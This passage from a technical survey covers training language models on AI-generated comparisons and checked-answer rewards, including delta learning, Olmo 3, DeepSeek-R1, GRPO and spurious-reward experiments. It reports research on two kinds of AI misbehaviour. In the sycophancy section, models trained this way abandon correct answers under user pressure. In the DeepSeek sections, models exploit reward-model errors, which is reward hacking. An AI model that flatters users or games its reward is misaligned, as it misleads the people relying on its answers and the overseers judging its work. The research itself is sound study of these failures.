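| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.8 | 63.0 |

Training on the best unjudged pairs worked as well as training on the judged ones. The gains on MATH are weak evidence for the hypothesis, though they look the most impressive, because all three preferred teachers were already better at MATH than the student. GSM8K is a fairer test because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 66.2% of those problems, almost ten points below the student. The student still improved by 3.8 points.

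The gain was much smaller when Geng and colleagues made sure that the preferred responses were no better than the student's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 63.2. A difference in quality between the paired responses seems to be enough for some improvement, but most of the large gains came with teachers that were better than the student at something.

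Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work for logistic regression, a simple classifier that can be pictured as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. The smaller the angle between this arrow and the true one, the more accurate the classifier. Training pushes the student's arrow towards the stronger teacher's and away from the weaker teacher's. If the cosines of the teachers' angles with the true arrow are 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers classify only about 60% and 53% of cases correctly, but the difference between their arrows still has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the true direction.

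A student with a cosine of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. For this student, the useful part of the push is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072, and the student improves if this exceeds a noise term that measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's error. The noise is usually small because two unrelated errors in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Training must also stop before the student absorbs the teachers' mistakes. Language models that learned from much the same web text may share more of their errors than this argument assumes, so the proof is more useful for explaining how delta learning can work than for predicting when it will.

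Training on comparisons made without human raters doesn't always improve the student. Among 21 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, a larger gap in quality generally gave a better student, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. During that training both responses became less probable, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the student writes.

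### Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used delta learning on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. Ettinger and colleagues treated preference training as a way to add capability. Other teams building open models for mathematics and code had mostly left it out, since researchers saw it mainly as a way to match human tastes.

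Their Think models write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with much of the reasoning written by other models, such as DeepSeek R1. For DPO, the team gathered up to 200,000 prompts and paired a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. They filtered the preferred responses for unsuitable content but not the rejected ones, because they thought a wrong response might provide a useful contrast.

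To see whether the contrast mattered, they also fine-tuned a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the preferred responses alone. AIME is a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | After SFT | More SFT on the 32B responses | DPO, 32B over 0.6B | Qwen3 32B itself |
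|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 78.2 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 83.2 |

Training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse on all ten tests, while training it to prefer the same responses over bad ones raised its average by 2.6 points. It's not clear why imitation did harm. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the responses were weaker than those the model had already learned from, but Qwen3 32B outscored the model on every test, so a perfect imitator would have improved. The experiment shows that a model can learn from the contrast between a strong teacher's responses and bad ones even when copying the strong responses no longer helps. It doesn't show a model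 surpassing its teachers, because Qwen3 32B had the higher scores.

The next comparison adds RLVR. Each column is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
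| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

The full sequence had the best average, and DPO alone beat RLVR alone by 0.8 points, but the order varied a good deal by test. The model with DPO and no RLVR did best on both coding tests and AIME 2024. RLVR without DPO slightly beat the full sequence on ZebraLogic and IFEval, and came within two points of it on AIME 2025 and MMLU. The team also found that models ended up about equal with or without DPO on OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that the RLVR training targeted directly. So the preference stage helped least where a checked reward could train the skill directly.

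These scores come from one run each. When the team repeated evaluations of the same model, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps of three points. Scores could vary more between separate training runs. The RLVR columns also reflect some AI feedback, because about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored the responses to those.

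DPO helped the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, much more. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised MATH from 65.1% to 79.6% and AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 23.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised these to 87.3% and 44.3%. Longer responses may explain part of the gain from DPO. Larger models write longer responses, so a student trained to prefer their responses writes more too, and Ettinger and colleagues note that MATH and AIME scores rise with response length. When they limited the difference in length between paired chat responses, mathematics scores after DPO were lower. A model that has learned to write out more of its working may be using an ability it already had, much like a model told to think step by step.

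The Instruct models were trained on both delta-learning pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The average score on nine tests rose from 51.9% after SFT to 57.6% with delta-learning pairs alone, 57.4% with judged pairs alone, and 60.4% with both. At first, the team made the judged pairs with a better judge and better models to write the responses, but the result (55.4%) was no improvement on their older data. They suspect that all the responses were too good to differ in a useful way. Scores rose once they made sure that weak models contributed responses and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

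### More problems solved, or the same ones more often

Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO also raised pass@k on AIME for k up to 32, and concluded that the training had expanded what the model could solve. But 32 attempts is a small number, so a higher pass@32 could still come from sharpening.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to translate a problem stated in words into a logical program, run it through Z3 (software that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true), and revise the program until they settle on an answer. The team sampled many attempts from a teacher model and used those that reached the right answer with a sound program for SFT. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer these attempts over ones that failed or that reached the right answer with poor support. The labels came from answer keys and automatic checks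 of the programs, so no person or language model had to choose between attempts.

Ganguly and colleagues gave each model four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model solved another 25 that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model missed, for a net gain of 17. Most of the gain was in reliability, as the share of problems solved on all four attempts, which the researchers call pass^4, rose from 89.2% with SFT to 91.7% with DPO, or by about 180 problems.

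However, the SFT model had missed only 33 problems, so there was hardly any room to show expansion. Many of the questions were also multiple choice, where four guesses go a long way. A smaller test on five harder benchmarks leaves more room:

| 4B model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
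| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

DPO again did little to improve coverage but raised reliability by three points. Further SFT with the same amount of computation made the model just as reliable, so the gain here didn't require comparisons. In Olmo 3, however, further imitation had done harm. One likely reason is that Ganguly and colleagues kept only demonstrations that had passed their checks, while Olmo 3's preferred responses were whatever the larger model wrote.

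### Sycophantic agreement

When a rule labels the pairs, the student can pick up any difference between the teachers, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gives up correct answers under pressure. The test used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. The user then objected to the answer, with replies ranging from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and RLVR did not bring the rate back down.

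Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs. When trained on those pairs alone, the model gave way 35% of the time. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses were always preferred, the rate at which the trained model gave way fell to 0.6%.

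The training data contained almost nothing resembling this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of those, and the assistant never abandoned a right answer as a result. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help.

The trait could spread anyway through DPO's implied reward. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give a response. That reward favours whatever the preferred model is more likely to write than the other model, on any subject. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

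This reduces accuracy for someone trying to solve a problem, since a user's doubts can lead the model to abandon a correct solution. Benchmarks that allow only a single exchange don't detect this. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the measure, even though it would also keep its wrong answers. Blank and colleagues tested only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice facts, so the effect may differ in larger models and longer problems.

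### Human preferences at one remove

AI judges can, however, pass on the human preferences they learned from. The models that judged responses for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 very probably learned from such preferences, and even Constitutional AI began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons to be helpful. Success with AI feedback therefore shows that developers don't need new human comparisons for each model, but it doesn't show that they never needed any.

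The objection applies only partly to delta learning, which labels pairs by the rule that the larger model's response is better. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs and trained a second student on its choices. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs. The second student averaged 62.9%, against 63.4% for the student trained with the rule, so removing the judge's preferences did not lower the average. The second student scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4% against 57.7%), one of the few tests on which RLHF had clearly helped GPT-4, and lower on MATH (40.6% against 42.6%).

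Human preferences could still reach the student through the Qwen and Llama teachers that wrote the responses, because those models had already been post-trained, possibly on human preferences. They could also reach it through its SFT data, which for Tülu 3 included responses from GPT-4o. Delta learning may pass on less of this influence than imitation does. If both teachers went through similar preference training, its effects should partly cancel in the difference between them, leaving mainly what the larger model does better. The sycophancy result suggests that this cancellation is unreliable, because a habit can still be passed on if it is stronger in the larger model.

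Sequent-Prover's labels are cleaner because they depend on correct answers and working programs, but it also started from existing Qwen models. None of these experiments used teachers and students with no human preference data anywhere in their history, so they can't show that comparisons would work as well without such data.

At the end of the process, Ettinger and colleagues also made some comparisons themselves, choosing between candidate versions of Olmo 3 partly by reading responses to their own set of questions, which they call "vibe tests". For the Instruct model, they almost always preferred the version that wrote shorter responses, and they chose it after the DPO stage even though it scored lower on mathematics. That choice used human preferences to select a model without using them as training data. At 7 billion parameters, the model with shorter responses was also better after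 reinforcement learning, which the team thinks is because it could fit more useful reasoning into the limited response length.

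## Training on rewards for checked answers

RLVR rewards a response only if it passes an automatic check, so human preferences can influence the new model much less than they can through an AI judge or teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained this way directly from a base model, without demonstrations or preference data. The trained model solved competition mathematics far better than a conventionally post-trained version of the same base model.

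### How GRPO turns checks into training

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with other responses to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one problem.
2. A program gives each response a reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
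4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rarer.

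If none of the eight is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if some attempts came close. The same is true if all eight are correct. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts and fails in others. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only about 15% of such groups contain a correct response.

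Two further terms keep the updates small. If ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated it, and A is the advantage, training maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round brings no further gain. The KL penalty is the same kind as in RLHF, but DeepSeek set β at only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the model close to its base model for long.

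PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model itself, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH with a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it needs less memory and computation.

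### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt template briefly described a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering a user, and then gave the problem. The model received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had found that, in long training runs, models learn to exploit the reward models' errors.

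In 10,400 training steps, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged about 38%.

The responses also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as they were at the start, although training did not directly reward their use. Responses in which the model rechecked its work were presumably correct more often, so training made them more common. "Wait" was rare until about step 8,000 and then increased sharply. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so part of the gain seems to have come from allowing longer responses.

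The best comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after conventional SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score. On the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad (CNMO), it scored 43.2% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't need human preference data to succeed reliably on its first attempt at mathematics problems with checkable answers. They don't show that preference training harmed DeepSeek-V3, because the two models also differ in how long they reason before answering.

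R1-Zero was good at mathematics but was not a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, perhaps because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because an unreadable solution with the right answer received the full accuracy reward. On IFEval, the test of following checkable instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6% and DeepSeek-V3's 86.1%. It solved only 12.2% of tasks in Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test on which DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.6%. That test requires changes in a particular format, so a model can fail it without being bad at programming.

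The success of reinforcement learning also depended on the base model. The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, reports that earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models started to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning, but it reached 72.6% with SFT alone on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek's larger models had generated. Once a larger model has learned from checked answers, training a smaller one to imitate it can therefore work better than applying reinforcement learning to the smaller model directly.

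### The full R1 pipeline

To make the model usable, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, which produced three intermediate versions:

1. **SFT on several thousand solutions (Dev1).** R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning on checked answers (Dev2).** This added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
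3. **SFT on about 800,000 examples (Dev3).** DeepSeek started again from the base model. About 600,000 examples were reasoning problems, with responses sampled from the model after the previous stage and filtered for correctness. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards (R1).** This lasted 1,700 steps, and rewards based on preferences entered only in the last 400.

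Even the preferences about helpfulness came from an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. The model judged each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also trained a second reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

The scores of the intermediate versions show roughly what each stage did. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and its figures are ratings like those in chess. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use a version of GPT-4 to compare responses to open-ended requests. The other figures are per cent correct:

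| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

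Dev1 was much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but worse at mathematics, by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the decline to the small number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then recovered most of the loss on AIME and about half of it on CNMO, while the Arena-Hard score fell slightly.

The final stage, by contrast, added less than two points on AIME, CNMO and LiveCodeBench, but 25.5 on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The preference rewards probably explain much of the gain on the last two, which measure what a judge likes, though the stage also introduced training on general instructions.

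The Codeforces rating is an exception, because it rose by 283 points in the same stage. The preference rewards probably did not cause this rise. They were absent for the first 1,300 steps, and in a separate DeepSeek experiment, Codeforces performance fell as scores from the helpfulness reward model rose. DeepSeek kept the training on preference rewards short because of this reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being better.

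R1-Zero still has the highest score in the table on CNMO, and it also beat R1 on GPQA, 75.8% to 71.5%. The stages that made the model more agreeable may therefore have reduced its accuracy on some kinds of problem. In programming, R1 was much better than R1-Zero, and the gains came from SFT as well as reinforcement learning.

Base models had needed solved examples in their prompts to do well, but DeepSeek found that such examples consistently made R1 perform worse. It recommends that users simply describe the problem and the format they want.

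### What people still contributed

R1-Zero used no human preference data, but it relied on much other human work. People wrote most of the pretraining text and most of the problems, which included 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, as well as multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Each problem needed a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek's researchers chose the template, the tags and the mix of subjects.

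An answer key is a human judgement about the problem, made before the model has written anything, and it doesn't depend on whether a reader finds the response clear, polite or convincing. Relying on answer keys also limits what the method can teach. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine automatically whether they are correct.

### Whether the base model had learned from other assistants

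Human preferences could also have reached R1-Zero through its pretraining text. DeepSeek says it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

This differs from the accusation in the press in January 2025 that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested that it worked without such copying.

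In one control experiment, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first model of the kind that reasons at length before answering, so Qwen's pretraining text couldn't have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps, Qwen scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

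This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning without examples from a reasoning model. It is weaker evidence on whether human preferences are necessary, because the control doesn't exclude ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which were on the web well before August 2024. DeepSeek also compared the trained model with the instruction-tuned version instead of the base model, so the 14-point difference on AIME 2024 doesn't directly measure what the training added.

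Still, text from other assistants is a poor explanation for most of R1-Zero's success. DeepSeek-V3 came from the same base model, trained on the same web pages, but scored only half as well on AIME. Answers copied from the web might explain how the base model got its first 15.6% right, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward, but they don't readily explain the rise to 77.9%.

The base model may also have seen the test problems before. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, but this filter can't catch paraphrases. Prior exposure is less of a concern for the CNMO result, because DeepSeek says its pretraining text ended in July 2024, before that competition. R1 (the full model) also solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

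### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, computes rewards without human preferences or an answer key. The model answers each problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each response that matches it gets a reward of 1. The researchers trained directly on the test questions without their answers. They report that the trained model could score higher than the majority vote it had learned from, and came close to a model trained on the same questions with correct answers.

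The method works when a model's most common answer is usually right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by sampling 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a small Qwen model. Very common answers were mostly correct and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers in between could be either, and they produced most of the misleading rewards.

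*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, the wrong answer may win by chance in a small sample, but taking more samples makes this less likely. If the percentages are reversed, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

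Training then makes the error worse. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates, a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more popular, and is then more likely to win the next vote. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that a model trained on labels from its own majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of the labels fell steadily before the collapse. Removing the wrong labels kept the training stable, which is good evidence that they were the main cause of the collapse. But the researchers needed the correct answers to know which labels to remove.

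*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) doesn't compare final answers at all. Its method, Intuitor, rewards the model for self-certainty, which measures how strongly its next-token probabilities favour some tokens over others. The paper reports that on mathematics Intuitor matched GRPO trained using correct answers, and that it sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code. Intuitor resembles Karan and Du's power sampling, except that it changes the model's weights. Both can fail when a model is confident but wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and proposes using the signal more selectively to sustain them.

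### Random and wrong rewards

Many of these results come from Qwen models, and one experiment cast doubt on what such results mean. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers.

Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers, gives earlier figures for more kinds of reward:

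| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 |
| Answers that match the majority vote | 23.2 |
| Only wrong answers | 21.2 |
| Any answer in the expected box | 19.8 |
| Random choice | 15.8 |

On this model and this test, rewarding the majority-vote answer worked nearly as well as rewarding the answer in the key, but so did rewarding wrong answers. When a label-free method does well here, the gain may therefore have little to do with which answers it rewards.

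Random rewards should do nothing on average, because every response is equally likely to get one. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping creates a bias. If ε is 0.2, the clip stops a token with a 5% probability from rising above 6% in one round. A token with a 90% probability would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so the clip limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. Over many random updates, the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

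In Qwen2.5-Math, one such tendency is to write mathematical solutions as Python code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, and this model's responses are more often correct when they include such code. Spurious rewards often didn't improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Strengthening a model's habits won't improve its mathematics if none of its common habits help with mathematics.

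Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Alibaba's official chat template substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it reached without the template when it always chose the most probable token. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page that accompanies the experiments, reports that a "spurious prompt" improved the same model's result by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized ones and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

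Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to contamination: the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that portion alone, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero.

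They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This supports the contamination account, but a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long sums of random numbers, so the result doesn't exclude Shao's explanation.

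*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that contamination of the training data can't explain the gains it found, because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the memorized problems were in the test set, so this doesn't rule out contamination. The paper instead suggests that random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question still open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappear on AIME 2025.

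In the most informative later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided memorized test problems by generating their own grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at successive points in its pretraining and midtraining. For a version saved shortly after midtraining began, random rewards raised average accuracy by 26.8 points from 13.5%, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and random rewards raised average accuracy by more than 10 points for only three of the 12 midtraining versions.

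What the model has already learned seems to matter more than the responses that happen to get rewarded. Mao and colleagues gave the same responses with the same random rewards to a version from the end of pretraining and to one from early midtraining. When the midtraining version had written the responses, the two gained 2.9 and 13.7 points on average. In another test they replaced the problems with random tokens. As long as the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the training must have drawn on something the model could already do. (The best run is a flattering measure, since finding it requires correct answers.)

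*Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control, so that researchers can see how much of a gain depends on the rewards being correct. Mao and colleagues' experiment includes this control. When the rewards were applied to OLMo 2 at the end of its ordinary pretraining, before any SFT or preference training, accuracy on the generated problems started at 2.5%. Random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3 points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points, with individual correct-reward runs ending between 61.5% and 90.5%.

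## Whether reward training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Rewarding correct answers made the OLMo 2 base model far more accurate on new arithmetic problems. But a rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or became reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which better describes what RLVR usually does, and the answer affects which training signals could replace human preferences.

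### Base models overtake with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. Another team had trained these models with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers and using no SFT. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without solved examples, and the same sampling settings. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the hardest, such as AIME 2024.

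The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the starting models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

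Results on individual problems were similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not and failed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models find correct solutions more efficiently but does not extend their abilities beyond those of the base model.

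The team's own training runs give a less dramatic picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. Scores are in per cent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
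| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) more than doubled on both tests, while coverage hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered coverage, measured by pass@256, by 4.4 points. Stopping after 150 steps would therefore have kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided most of the loss in coverage. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's after the same short training.

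Part of the loss in coverage occurs because a trained model's attempts are more alike than a base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of the trained models until their output was as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

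### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so varied guesses can raise a model's score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model whose guesses are more varied than a trained model's could therefore catch up as k grows without being able to solve more problems.

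This objection applies much less to programming, because a program has to give the right output on every test, which is almost impossible to do by accident. The curves cross in programming too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

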